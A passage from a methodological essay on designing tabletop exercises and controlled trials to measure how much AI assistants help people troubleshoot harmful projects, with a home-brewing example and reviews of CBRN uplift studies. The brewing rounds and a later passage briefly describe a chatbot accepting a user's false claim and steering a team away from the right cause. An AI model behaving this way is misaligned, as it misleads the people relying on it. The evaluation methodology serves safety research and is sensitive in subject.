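Such a sheet is hard to write. According to the 2026 paper by Vykopal and colleagues, designers naturally think in stories and struggle to specify conditions, such as which action triggers which message and what happens if nobody takes that action. Their software releases an inject after a set time or when a team reaches a milestone, which is a condition that is either true or false. It can also send teams down different branches. In a troubleshooting exercise, the branch where nobody checks the right thing is likely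 to be the one teams follow most often, so the organisers need to write it as carefully as the others.

The organisers also have to decide how much each inject reveals. If they tell players that the hose was dirty, players have nothing to diagnose. If they reveal only that the beer is sour, players have to find the cause but don't have to notice the problem themselves. In the most demanding version, the organisers say only that three weeks have passed, and players don't learn about the failure unless they say that they would taste the beer. Only this version tests the whole troubleshooting loop. But people who know they are in an exercise about failure will check everything, so some rounds need to contain no fault. Those rounds take up session time and give the organisers little to analyse.

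Compressed time is convenient, but players remember their earlier steps unrealistically well because what they did "last month" happened twenty minutes ago. A real team may have kept poor notes and may argue about which bottle was which. Players also don't get bored or lose their nerve while they wait. Spreading the rounds over several days would make the exercise somewhat more realistic, but players could then look things up or compare notes between sessions, and some wouldn't come back.

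### Talk, turns and the AI assistant

Free discussion is closer to how a group of friends would behave, but the loudest player can settle the matter before anyone else has thought about it. Formal turns give everyone a say and make the record easier to keep, but they also remove the influence of domineering leaders, who were one reason real programmes failed. The organisers could ask each player to write down the most likely cause privately before the group talks, to learn whether somebody had the right answer and was talked out of it. Writing an answer down may make people defend it more stubbornly, though.

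Players can put their questions to a live AI model or receive answers that the organisers prepared. Prepared answers are the same for every team, and an expert can check them beforehand. But they cover only the questions that someone anticipated, and an assistant's usefulness depends partly on how people phrase their questions and what they leave out. A live model lets the organisers observe these effects, but it may give different answers to the same question, and the company may change it during the study. Using one fixed version and saving every message partly solves these problems.

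A live model is also not given the fault sheet, so its advice is about real beer, while the adjudicator rules by what the organisers wrote. If the organisers got something wrong, the adjudicator will penalise players for following good advice. Someone who knows the task well should therefore check the fault sheet for errors before any team sees it.

### Ruling on remedies

Wargamers have argued about adjudication since the nineteenth century. The Prussian army's early war game settled fights with dice and tables. Later officers found this slow and artificial, and preferred to let an experienced umpire decide. An umpire can judge ideas that the tables don't cover, but is less consistent from one player to the next.

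A troubleshooting exercise can use both. The fault sheet gives the result of every action it covers. When a team proposes something else, two adjudicators separately estimate the chance that it would work, the facilitator averages their estimates, and a die roll decides the outcome. The adjudicators write down their reasons, and a later team that tries the same action gets the same odds. Ideally, the adjudicators would see only a plain description of the action, without knowing whether a chatbot suggested it.

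The adjudicators will sometimes disagree badly. Fifteen experts who rated a model's answers for a later paper in the Biothreat Benchmark Generation series, by Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), also disagreed. The researchers discarded any score more than a quarter of the scale away from the median, which moved the medians by less than 2%. In an exercise it would be better to keep both estimates. If one adjudicator thinks a remedy would nearly always work and the other thinks it almost never would, nobody knows whether the team recovered, and the organisers should check whether their conclusion holds with the stricter estimate. Critics of the format have a more basic worry, that the result comes from the adjudicators.

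Facilitators make mistakes too, and a study included in the earlier review by Vykopal and colleagues sorts these into errors of commission and errors of omission. In a troubleshooting exercise, a facilitator could make the first kind by raising an eyebrow when someone mentions the hose, and the second by forgetting to mention a smell that the players asked about, which could cause the team to lose a whole batch. Preparing written answers to the most likely questions reduces both risks.

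### What to record

The log should record the causes the players considered, when each came up and who raised it. It should also record the checks they made, the remedy they chose, the ruling, what they had left afterwards and whether they decided to go on. It should include every message to and from the assistant, and what the players did in response to each answer. In their test of the model, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues had to ask experts to guess how likely a user would be to accept each response, whereas the organisers of an exercise can see whether the players accept it.

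The software platform in the student exercises records messages, tool use and when each team reaches a milestone. It can't detect when a player has stopped believing an explanation, so someone still has to listen to the players.

In one method from the earlier review, observers rate a team's timeliness, accuracy, relevance, completeness and cost-effectiveness at four points: when the team observes, makes sense of what it sees, decides and acts. These points are close to the steps of the troubleshooting loop, so the method would be easy to adapt. But it would produce twenty scores per failure, which is probably too many for one observer to record during a fast conversation. Scoring from a recording would be slower but more reliable.

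The debrief comes straight after play, while people still remember what they were thinking. The facilitator should ask each player to write down what caused the failure before reading out the fault sheet, because once players know the answer, most will feel that they had suspected it all along. The facilitator can then ask what misled them, and whether they chose anything because it seemed like what the organisers wanted. Batalis and colleagues also used their debriefs to find problems with the scenario. After the answer is revealed, those players can't face the same fault again, and they may tell the next team.

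### A brewing exercise in three rounds

Three friends want forty bottles of home-brewed beer for a wedding in ten weeks. They can follow a recipe but don't understand much of the science. They have £90. Each batch costs £25 and takes three weeks, so they can make three more after the one they have just bottled. The bride runs the only brewing shop in town and the beer is a surprise, so they can't ask her for advice. They would settle for fewer bottles or, at worst, supermarket beer. This team has a chatbot, while other teams get only a search engine.

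On Zhang's scale, the friends are in the lowest tier for everything except knowledge, where they are in the second, and time, where they are in the fourth. (The taxonomy is for attackers, but it fits wedding guests equally well, which shows how much a profile leaves out when it omits motive.)

According to the fault sheet, the bottling hose is dirty inside. The beer is fine until it passes through the hose. Replacing the hose fixes the problem, but rinsing it or buying new yeast does not help. The players may ask about anything that three friends could see, smell, taste or measure with a kitchen thermometer.

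In round one, the facilitator tells the friends that the first batch tastes sour. They ask how warm the cupboard was, and she says it was about right. They ask whether the beer was already sour before they bottled it, and she says nobody tasted it then. The chatbot lists several possible causes, including the yeast and dirty equipment. The friends spend £5 on new yeast and decide to soak everything in hot soapy water. The fault sheet covers the yeast but not the soaking, so the two adjudicators estimate the chance that soaking would fix the hose. Their estimates are 20% and 40%, which average 30%, so the soaking works if the facilitator rolls a three or lower on a ten-sided die. She rolls an eight, so it fails.

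Round two starts three weeks later with the news that the second batch is also sour. One player says they can rule out dirty equipment because they have cleaned it all. He types this into the chatbot, which accepts it and moves on to ingredients and temperature. Another player remembers the question nobody could answer in round one and suggests tasting the beer at every step. They brew the third batch with no other changes.

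In round three, they learn that the third batch tasted fine on bottling day and is now sour. They work out that something goes wrong during bottling, but they can't tell whether it is the hose or the bottles. One friend wants to give up and spend the remaining £35 at the supermarket, but the other two outvote her. They buy a new hose for £8, scald the bottles and brew a last batch. According to the fault sheet, a new hose works, so they have forty bottles for the wedding with a week to spare.

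| Logged | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes considered | Yeast, dirty equipment, warmth | Ingredients, warmth; equipment rejected | Hose, bottles |
| Remedy chosen | New yeast, soaking | None, but tastings added | New hose, scalded bottles |
| Ruling | Fails (die roll) | Fails, but tastings narrow down the cause | Works |
| Go on or stop? | Go on, unanimous | Go on, unanimous | Go on, two to one |
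| Left afterwards | 7 weeks, £60 | 4 weeks, £35 | 1 week, £2 |

The organisers have to choose what counts as a diagnosis before they see the logs, because the choice determines how long the diagnosis took. The players mentioned dirty equipment within minutes. They took six weeks and two more batches to act on the belief that the fault lay in the bottling, and they never established that it was the hose. Organisers could sensibly use any of these three events as the end point.

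Success and diagnosis also need separate entries. If the die had shown a two in round one, the second batch would have come out well, and the friends might have credited the new yeast and carried that false belief into their next project.

The chatbot named the right kind of cause in round one, but helped the team dismiss it in round two after a player unknowingly gave it false information. A human player had the idea that saved the project, yet a study that recorded only outcomes would count this as a success for a team with AI.

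Any score for good method should also depend on how many attempts remain. When the friends change two things at once in round three, they still won't know which one mattered. An observer could fairly mark them down for that in round one, but with only one batch left, they have little use for the knowledge, and changing everything suspicious is the best thing they can do.

### Information hazards and what each precaution costs

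The organisers could publish the brewing logs unedited, but they couldn't do that with logs about a weapon. A log in which an expert explains why a team's remedy wouldn't work is arguably more dangerous than the team's original plan, because it corrects the plan.

A harmless or abstract task avoids most of this. In an abstract version, the players learn that "stage two" has failed and that a test result is low. Search engines and chatbots have no information about an invented stage, so the organisers would have to write a handbook for it, and every team would reason from the same few pages. That is a fair test of reasoning about failure, but it removes much of the knowledge that an AI model might have added. A real but harmless task, such as working out why a batch of beer went bad, keeps that knowledge available, though perhaps too much of it, because so much has been written about bad beer.

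Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues make a related objection to using substitutes when testing models. Public information about agents with a military history differs from that about ordinary laboratory organisms, so a model may perform better or worse with one than with the other. They prepared one version of their questions that named the agent and two with a placeholder for users to fill in. They also supplied no correct answers, which made the named version less hazardous. A troubleshooting exercise can't take that precaution, because its fault sheet is a list of correct answers.

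If the organisers do need realistic details, they can share them only with vetted people. The first Ackerman paper, for example, publishes a general outline of a biological attack in 27 elements but restricts the ordered list of 117 tasks to vetted users, because the list might serve as a blueprint. Vetting players allows a more realistic scenario, but the people who pass are likely to be professionals with steady jobs and a record of following rules, which makes them less realistic as attackers. They also still leave with whatever the exercise taught them.

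Another precaution is to show each player and adjudicator only one stage, so that nobody learns the whole process. But an error in one stage often shows up in the next. The Ackerman team dropped the usual term "biothreat chain" because its experts described a process with feedback loops and alternative routes. The brewers narrowed down their fault by comparing the beer before and after bottling, which they couldn't have done if different people had handled the two steps without talking to each other.

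Finally, someone who didn't run the exercise should review anything the organisers want to publish. Experts in the third Ackerman paper rated, from 0 to 10, how hazardous each of the model's answers would be if it became public, and the reviewer could rate log entries in the same way. The reviewer would also need to read the log as a whole, because entries that are harmless separately may be hazardous together. Even a model's name may need to be withheld, as it was in the same paper because the model refused so few of the researchers' questions.

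Each deletion makes the study harder to check. If readers learn only that a team proposed a remedy and the adjudicators rejected it, an outside expert can't tell whether the adjudicators were right. Zhang proposes a public registry of actor profiles and results, with the dual-use details removed, which would at least let outsiders see what the organisers had planned before they saw any results. A second set of vetted experts would still have to read the full logs to check the rulings.

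## How can an exercise measure what AI adds?

To measure what AI adds, organisers need to compare teams that use it with teams that face the same fault without it, and they need enough teams for chance differences to average out. A single team's log can't show what its assistant contributed. The friends with the sour beer, for example, might have thought of tasting it at every step without a chatbot, or thought of it sooner.

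### Two arms and one fault sheet

In the simplest design, every team gets internet access and the same brief, budget, time and fault sheet, and half the teams also get an AI assistant. A computer picks those teams at random, so that keen or skilled people can't choose to have the assistant. If the two groups' results then differ by more than chance would explain, the assistant is the most likely reason.

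The plain descriptions that the adjudicators read must not reveal a team's arm. An action suggested by a chatbot may come with neat reasons and exact quantities, and an adjudicator may rule generously because it sounds competent. The exercise would then show uplift that isn't real. Whoever writes the descriptions should therefore give them all the same form, and the organisers can ask the adjudicators afterwards to guess each team's arm. If they guess right much more than half the time, the blinding failed.

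Keeping AI out of the internet arm is also getting harder. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their links, and players have chatbots on their phones. If the organisers block all of this, they compare the assistant with an internet that hardly anyone uses any more. If they allow it, they measure only what the new assistant adds to the AI that people already have. Both comparisons are reasonable, and companies differ on which to use. Gupta and colleagues, in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, use a traditional search engine as their baseline, but they note that Meta's safety framework includes existing AI in the baseline, along with textbooks and the internet. The same model could show large uplift over a traditional search engine but none over a baseline that includes existing AI.

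### What to count

| Outcome | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | Whether the team settles on the true cause before the debrief | A team that lists ten causes will probably include the right one |
| Rounds needed | The round in which it settles on that cause | Teams that never find the cause have no number |
| Wrong turns | Attempts and money spent on a false explanation | A cheap test that rules something out is not a wrong turn |
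| Persistence | When the team stops, and why | Stopping can be good judgement |
| Stages finished | Stages complete when the budget runs out | An easy stage counts as much as a hard one |

The number of rounds is the easiest of these to misread. Suppose there are ten teams in each arm. In the internet arm, four teams find the cause, all in the second round. In the AI arm, four find it in the first round and another four in the fourth. The AI arm is never behind. It has four diagnoses after one round, when the internet arm has none, and it finishes with eight against four. Yet the average for teams that found the cause is 2.5 rounds with AI and 2 without it, which makes the assistant seem to slow people down. The AI arm's average is higher only because the assistant helped some slow teams that would otherwise have failed. Comparing the share of teams that have found the cause by the end of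 each round avoids this problem.

If teams can fix every fault within their budget, carrying on always looks wise, and an assistant that never advises anyone to stop will score well. To avoid this, the organisers could include a fault that no team can fix within its budget. An assistant that keeps teams spending on that fault isn't helping them.

Average scores hide most of the variation between teams. Suppose that in a four-stage project, every team in the internet arm finishes two stages. In the AI arm, half the teams finish all four and half finish none, perhaps because the assistant agreed with a wrong first guess. Both arms average two stages, but only the AI arm produced complete projects. An average plan score has the same weakness. For a study of risk, the share of teams that finish is probably the best main outcome, and the other measures can help explain it.

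The organisers should choose that main outcome before play. If they test five unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level and the assistant does nothing, they have a 23% chance of at least one "significant" result. The usual remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. This makes each test stricter, so the study needs more teams.

### How many teams?

Suppose the organisers expect 20% of teams to finish without AI and want to be able to detect a rise to 50%. They accept a 5% risk of declaring an effect when there is none, and they want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. A standard formula for the number of teams in each arm is

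$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is 0.2, $p_2$ is 0.5 and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.35. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The top of the fraction comes to about 3.46 and the bottom is 0.09, so each arm needs 39 teams. (A more cautious version of the formula, which allows for the fact that teams come in whole numbers, gives 45.)

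| What the organisers want to detect | Teams in each arm |
|---|---|
| A rise from 20% to 50% | 39 |
| The same rise, with a correction for five outcomes | 58 |
| A rise from 20% to 35% | 138 |
| A rise from 45% to 60% | 173 |

Halving the effect to be detected more than triples the number of teams needed, because the formula uses the square of the difference between the arms. Thirty percentage points is a very large effect. An assistant that raised the share of teams that finish from 20% to 35% would matter a great deal to anyone worried about attacks, and a study of 78 teams would probably miss that increase.

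These are numbers of teams, not players. Four friends who share a conversation and a batch of sour beer produce one result, because they fail together. With teams of four, 78 teams means 312 people. An analyst who counted players might think that ten teams in each arm were enough, since that makes forty people, but each arm would have only ten results. Using lone players would cut the number of people needed to 78, but the results would then apply to lone attackers rather than teams.

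Giving each team several faults adds a little information. If $\rho$ is the correlation between one team's results on different faults, then $k$ faults provide about as much information as $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ separate teams with one fault each. With three faults and a correlation of 0.4, that is about 1.7 teams. This gain applies to outcomes measured once for each fault, such as correct diagnosis, but not to project completion, which is measured only once per team.

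Suppose a cheaper exercise has six teams in each arm, and the assistant raises the chance of finishing a project from 20% to 50%. With Fisher's exact test, a common choice for small samples, the organisers have about a 3.5% chance of a statistically significant result. One time in five, the AI arm will finish no more projects than the other arm. If the assistant has no effect, the AI arm will still finish at least two more projects than the other about 13% of the time, and that gap could be mistaken for a real benefit.

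So a dozen teams can rarely establish that AI has an effect, and a disappointing result from them is only weak evidence against one. They can still reveal kinds of mistakes that a larger study could count, such as when two teams drop the right explanation after a chatbot agrees with a false statement. A small exercise can also show that the fault teams must diagnose is too easy to find. If eleven of twelve teams find the dirty hose in the first round, an assistant has little room to improve the result.

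Most studies in this field have been small. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear uplift, five of which had 15 or fewer participants, teams or groups.

### What can spoil the comparison

A model may refuse to answer, and how a study should handle this depends on what it is meant to measure. If the aim is to learn what a released product adds, refusals should count as part of its effect, because attackers would meet them too. Measuring what the model could do without its safeguards takes a version that doesn't refuse, which usually requires the company's cooperation. A third arm would allow both comparisons but would require another 39 teams. A brewing exercise avoids refusals, so it may overstate how much the same product would help someone with a harmful project. In any design, the analysts should keep teams whose assistant refused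 in the AI arm, because without them the arm is no longer a randomly chosen group.

Players also differ in how well they use AI. One describes every step and asks what to check, while another types "beer sour why" and accepts the first answer. With few teams, most of the experienced users can easily end up in one arm by chance. Organisers can ask about experience in advance and split each level evenly between the arms, as Gupta and colleagues tried to do. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show whether experience changes the uplift. Detecting a difference in uplift between experienced and inexperienced users takes about four times as many teams as detecting a single uplift of the same size.

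Honest mistakes by adjudicators make real effects harder to detect. Suppose that in both arms they wrongly fail 15% of the teams that should have finished and wrongly pass 15% of those that shouldn't. True finishing rates of 20% and 50% then appear as 29% and 50%, which shrinks the difference from 30 points to 21. Each arm then needs 84 teams instead of 39 to detect the difference, so spending a week on a better fault sheet may be cheaper than recruiting more players.

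Finally, the model may be out of date before anyone reads the results. Recruiting, running and scoring 78 teams takes months, and companies release new models faster than that. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about such problems in human uplift studies. The solutions they describe include standard task libraries and infrastructure that tracks versions. With a stored fault sheet and fixed software, organisers could repeat an exercise on a new model fairly quickly. They would still need a new internet arm each time, because the players and the internet also change. They would also have to keep the fault sheet secret, or it might end up in a later model's training data.

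Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that uncertain biological data and the role of tacit knowledge make it hard to measure uplift, and therefore to set credible baselines and track change over time. A tabletop exercise avoids the first problem by using invented data, but it avoids the second only by leaving out manual skill.

### A large study with a rule fixed in advance

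Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights ran a study of adequate size. It tested a model before release, apparently one of Amazon's own. The study was a planning trial, not a troubleshooting exercise, but most of its parts would transfer to one.

They begin with their Threshold Exceedance Criteria, which set out what a study must show before anyone says that a model provides uplift. The first group defines the participants as people with minimal technical training, which for biology means at least one relevant college course but no completed degree in the life sciences. The second defines the threat, which must cover the main stages of an attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties. The third requires the model to produce "material uplift" over public tools and to give instructions of expert quality, practical and reliable enough to lead to success.

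More than 2,000 people registered, and 527 took part. (The group sizes in the paper's results table add up to 531.) Although the paper calls them "red teams", they seem to have worked as individuals, each with a written profile of the attacker to play. Each of the four weapon domains had three groups. One planned for six hours with a search engine, and another for six hours with the model. The third planned with the search engine on the first day, then spent four hours on the second day improving the same plans with the model.

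This design gives two measurements. "Generative" uplift is the difference between plans written with the model from the start and plans other people wrote without it. "Revisionist" uplift is the difference between the third group's first-day and second-day plans. At least two technical experts and two specialists in how terrorists operate scored each plan without knowing whether the writer had used the model. Facilitators had already removed giveaways such as "the LLM told me". When two scores differed by at least three points on an 11-point scale or 30 points on a percentage scale, another expert joined in.

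Uplift counts as material if at least one metric meets two conditions for both kinds of uplift. The difference must be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, and it must be at least 10% of the metric's range. The second condition excludes differences that are statistically significant in a very large study but too small to matter.

By this rule, the model gave material uplift only in the radiological domain. Experts rated its instructions as expert-level in 19% of cases for biology and 69% for chemistry, both above the 10% that the criterion requires. Expert-level instructions therefore didn't guarantee that users would write much better plans. Gupta and colleagues report that Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and that the model scored below the thresholds in a repeat test.

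The negative result for biology is weaker than it looks. The rule counts uplift as material only if a score rises by ten percentage points. Technical experts gave the biological plans that people wrote with the model an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon, so the rise would have been too small to count even if plans written without the model had scored zero. A rise from 1% to 7% would make delivery seven times as likely and still fail the test on that metric. Other metrics, such as accuracy, had more room to rise. Still, "no material uplift" here means no large absolute gain, and a study of rare successes should probably set a threshold for the ratio too.

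The reliability criterion has the opposite problem, because its threshold is lowest where past attackers did worst, which seems backwards for a test of danger. The threshold is the share of known plots in which the attackers got as far as using their weapon, which was 26% for biological plots and 7% for radiological ones. The radiological plans passed with 23%, a score that would have failed in biology. The experts also disagreed about the biological plans. Operational specialists gave them a 25% chance of delivery and technical experts gave them 7%, and the study uses the lower figure.

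Revisionist uplift doesn't measure troubleshooting, because nothing had failed between the two days. The scorers also had instructions to judge each stage as if all the earlier ones had worked, which is sensible for comparing plans but excludes recovery from failure from the score. No group revised its plans without the model, and people who spend four more hours on a plan will usually improve it whatever tools they have. The revisionist figure therefore combines the effect of the model with the effect of a second day.

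A troubleshooting exercise could fix all of these problems at once. On the second day, the organisers would tell two groups that the same stage had failed. One group would revise its plan with the search engine and the other with the model, and the scorers would judge how well each group recovered.

### From uplift to risk

Suppose such an exercise finds that AI raises finishing from 20% to 50%. That doesn't mean attacks become two and a half times as likely, because most people would never attempt one and most attempts could fail for reasons outside the exercise. Righetti offers a method for getting from one figure to the other. He states each worrying capability as the result of an imaginary trial, then works out how that result would change one or more factors in a chain. A system counts as an "AI Lab Coach", for example, if it lets an additional 10% of science graduates complete a demanding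 laboratory procedure within three months. The chain is

$$\text{expected deaths per year} = A \times L \times O \times R \times E \times D$$

$A$ is the number of people with enough education and money, $L$ the share who could do the laboratory work, and $O$ the share of those who would get past obstacles outside the laboratory. $R$ is the share who would try in a given year, $E$ the chance that a release starts an epidemic, and $D$ the number of deaths if it does.

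Righetti puts the number of science graduates with enough money at about 20 million worldwide. He assumes the share who could do the work rises from 1% to 11%, which takes the number of capable people from 200,000 to 2.2 million. He also doubles the share of graduates who would try, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million. Together, these changes multiply the graduates' part of the risk by 22. Half of that increase comes from the change in intent, which no trial of skill could measure. The total risk rises less, about sevenfold, because people with doctorates in laboratory biology account for much of the starting risk and their success rate only doubles, from 20% to 40%.

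For troubleshooting, the most useful part is Righetti's estimate of how long would-be attackers persevere, which enters the chain only indirectly, by affecting how many succeed in the laboratory. His central estimate is that the share still working roughly halves whenever the time doubles. Of those who put in a month, about 32% last three months, 16% last six and 8% last a year. The evidence is thin, and his range for the share lasting a year is 2% to 30%. It includes bomb plots and a survey of forecasters, with diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships as a check.

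If the central figures are about right, an assistant that shortened a project from a year to three months would quadruple the share of people who stay long enough to finish it. This effect would show up in the number of rounds needed and wrong turns taken. A trial that counts only successes at the end of three months would miss part of it.

Researchers can also ask people to make the conversion directly. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*). The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting questions.

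The experts estimated that an epidemic would be five times as likely in a world where AI passes the test. A model that passes it is probably better at many other things too, so the increase may not be due to its help with troubleshooting alone. The experts gave similar increases for several other capabilities in the survey, which suggests they may have treated each one as a sign of general progress.

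The condition has already been met. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model matched a group of top virologists on the test by April 2025, while most participants hadn't expected this until after 2030. If the conditional estimate were reliable, informed people should since have moved their estimates towards 1.5%.

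In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later survey by the same institute, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 forecasters and experts some months after the o3 result. The median estimate for a similar disaster was again 0.3%, so estimates don't seem to have risen fivefold when the condition came true. This isn't a clean test, because the respondents were a different mix and may not all have known about o3.

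Parry and colleagues also asked how the result of a laboratory trial would change the estimates. The median risk estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7% on the assumption that 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without it. A fivefold increase in the completion rate thus roughly doubled the estimated risk. Righetti's sevenfold rise is steeper partly because he considers only attacks by lone actors and very small groups. The survey's 0.3% also includes accidents, which an assistant for novices would hardly affect.

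The people who supply these conversions can mispredict trial results. The median respondent predicted that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in a real trial, but only 5% did. Virologists overestimated the most, with a median prediction of 40%. Of the 65 respondents who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk and nine raised it.

Organisers of a troubleshooting exercise could borrow the method and ask forecasters, before play begins, what risk they would estimate if 20%, 35% or 50% of the AI teams finished. Asking early prevents anyone from changing how results are converted into risk estimates to suit the outcome. It would also be an easy way to check whether the exercise is worth running, because if the estimates hardly differ between the lowest result and the highest, running it with 78 teams would reveal little about risk.

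## What have exercises and planning trials found?

The published studies closest to a troubleshooting exercise test whether AI helps people write better plans. Researchers detected no clear improvement in the early studies, which used models from 2023. In more recent trials, AI has improved the plans, but expert reviewers still find errors that would stop the project. None of these studies followed a team past its first failed step to see whether it would have fixed the problem.

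### Fifteen teams and two chatbots

The RAND study by Mouton and colleagues comes closest to a controlled attacker role-play. It used two unnamed chatbots available in the summer of 2023. The researchers wrote four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company, and three teams of three people worked on each. They randomly assigned one team to use only the internet and the other two to use the internet plus one chatbot each. They tried to give every team a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone used to working with language models. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work at most 80 hours.

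Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans for feasibility from 1 to 9. The main measure, viability, was the square root of the product of the biological and operational scores, which penalises plans with uneven scores. A plan that scores 3 on both gets 3, while one that scores 5 and 1 gets about 2.2.

Plans written with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and plans written without one averaged 3.52. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size (p = 0.64). None of the plans scored 7 or higher, the range the researchers labelled satisfactory.

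Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what these models could help with. Twelve teams can't really support a conclusion that firm. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the results fit anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that they could have detected only a difference of about one point, and estimate that detecting one of 0.22 would take ten times as many teams. (Because the number of teams depends on the square of the difference, it would probably be closer to twenty times.)

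The chatbots' safeguards also affected the result. One chatbot refused so many detailed questions that its teams mostly went back to searching the web. The other refused less often, but it was slow, and its users had to spend time checking its answers. The researchers didn't test a model without safeguards, so the study measured what two released products added in 2023 and provides little evidence of what the underlying models could have done.

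Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. Three extra teams worked on one of the scenarios with a chatbot. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and their plans scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was very experienced with language models but had no background in biology or operations. Its plan scored 5.24, the highest of all fifteen teams. The researchers attributed this mainly to the team's diligent reading of published papers, not to the chatbot.

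That score should also be discounted. Because the third team finished late, only four experts scored its plan, and they did so without the formal discussion held for the other plans. That discussion lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average, more than twice as much as access to a chatbot changed scores. Discussion among adjudicators in an exercise would probably have a similar effect, which is another reason to keep their first estimates as well as the final ruling.

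The study shows little about recovery from failure, because no step failed. One team with a chatbot got much of the biology wrong and built the rest of its plan on the mistake. In a real project, the mistake would probably have shown up as a failed step, and the team might have corrected it or blamed something else. In the study, it showed up only in the team's biological score, which was the lowest of any team and came too late for the players to respond.

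The chatbots' refusals were the only thing that went wrong for the players during the exercise, and they usually responded by returning to a tool they already trusted. Attackers may also return to a familiar method when another one fails. An assistant's first few answers would then be important, because players disappointed by them may never find out that later ones would have been better.

The players were also poor judges of how much they had gained. One team said it had got the information it needed from its chatbot, but it received the lowest viability score of the twelve main teams. Organisers who ask in a debrief whether the assistant helped should treat the answer as a record of how the players felt about it.

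### Attackers who preferred to do without the tool

In Batalis and colleagues' workshop, players in the attacker's role found that AI made their plans less efficient. This does not confirm the RAND result, because the AI was very different. It was a hypothetical set of disease surveillance capabilities that the groups had proposed in an earlier session, and players could not ask it questions. A chatbot that explains why a step has failed might be useful to the same attackers even if a surveillance tool is not.

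The workshop is better evidence about what role-play can reveal. Public debate at the time focused on AI tools that might help someone design a more dangerous agent. The groups found that these capabilities weren't much use for that and turned instead to ways of interfering with the surveillance system. If the organisers had asked them only to rate the tool's value for design, the answer would have been reassuring but would have missed the risk to surveillance.

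To get people to speak frankly about misuse, Batalis and colleagues also told everyone at the start that a third session would let them fix whatever weaknesses they found. This probably helped with experts who want the technology to succeed. It's less clear that it would make them behave like attackers, who don't have such a session.

The workshop's closest example of recovering from a setback came in that third session, though the players were then acting as government officials. One promising proposal needed legal powers that the agency in the scenario didn't have. The policy experts explained the problem, and the players changed the proposal to something the agency could do. This skipped the hard parts of troubleshooting, because someone at the table already knew what was wrong. The workshop had mixed its groups to include such people, but a small secretive cell can't count on having one.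 A main aim of a troubleshooting exercise would be to find out whether an AI assistant can take that person's place.

### A hundred people and GPT-4

In January 2024 OpenAI published a larger planning trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. Its 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students with some training in biology. Half of each group had only internet access, and the other half also had GPT-4, then the company's best model. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that was less likely to refuse, which avoided the problem that had hampered the RAND teams.

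On a ten-point scale, accuracy rose with GPT-4 by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for the biologists and 0.41 for the students. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Even a trial of this size could easily miss a useful effect. With 25 people in each arm, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which most people would call large. So the results are compatible with no effect or with a moderate one that a larger study would have confirmed.

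The biologists seemed to gain more than the students, but this difference is even less certain than the gains themselves, so it is weak evidence for any broader conclusion. If it is real, one explanation is that the biologists knew what to ask and could tell a good answer from a bad one. The same might then hold for troubleshooting, where asking a useful question depends on noticing the right details.

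OpenAI presented the trial as a step towards an early-warning system, a test the company could use to identify when a model needed closer attention. Low statistical power is a particular problem for that purpose, because a test that detects only large effects would give no warning until after models had already produced moderate ones.

### Fewer fatal errors, but no complete plan

Anthropic has published the most detailed series of planning trials since then in its system cards, the documents it releases with its Claude models to describe their abilities and safety tests. The 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4 examined how people would plan to acquire a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude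 with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte, rather than Anthropic, graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

The Institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it compared. It apparently counted only recent models, since OpenAI's trial from the previous year is missing from the comparison.

In a test Anthropic ran later in 2025, biologists with doctorates who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a difficult virology task as a group with the internet alone. How much uplift that represents depends on what is still wrong with their plans.

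Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or defence, wrote a complete laboratory protocol for a demanding published procedure. They had 16 hours. Graders marked the protocols out of 96 points and also checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the whole procedure fail.

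| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

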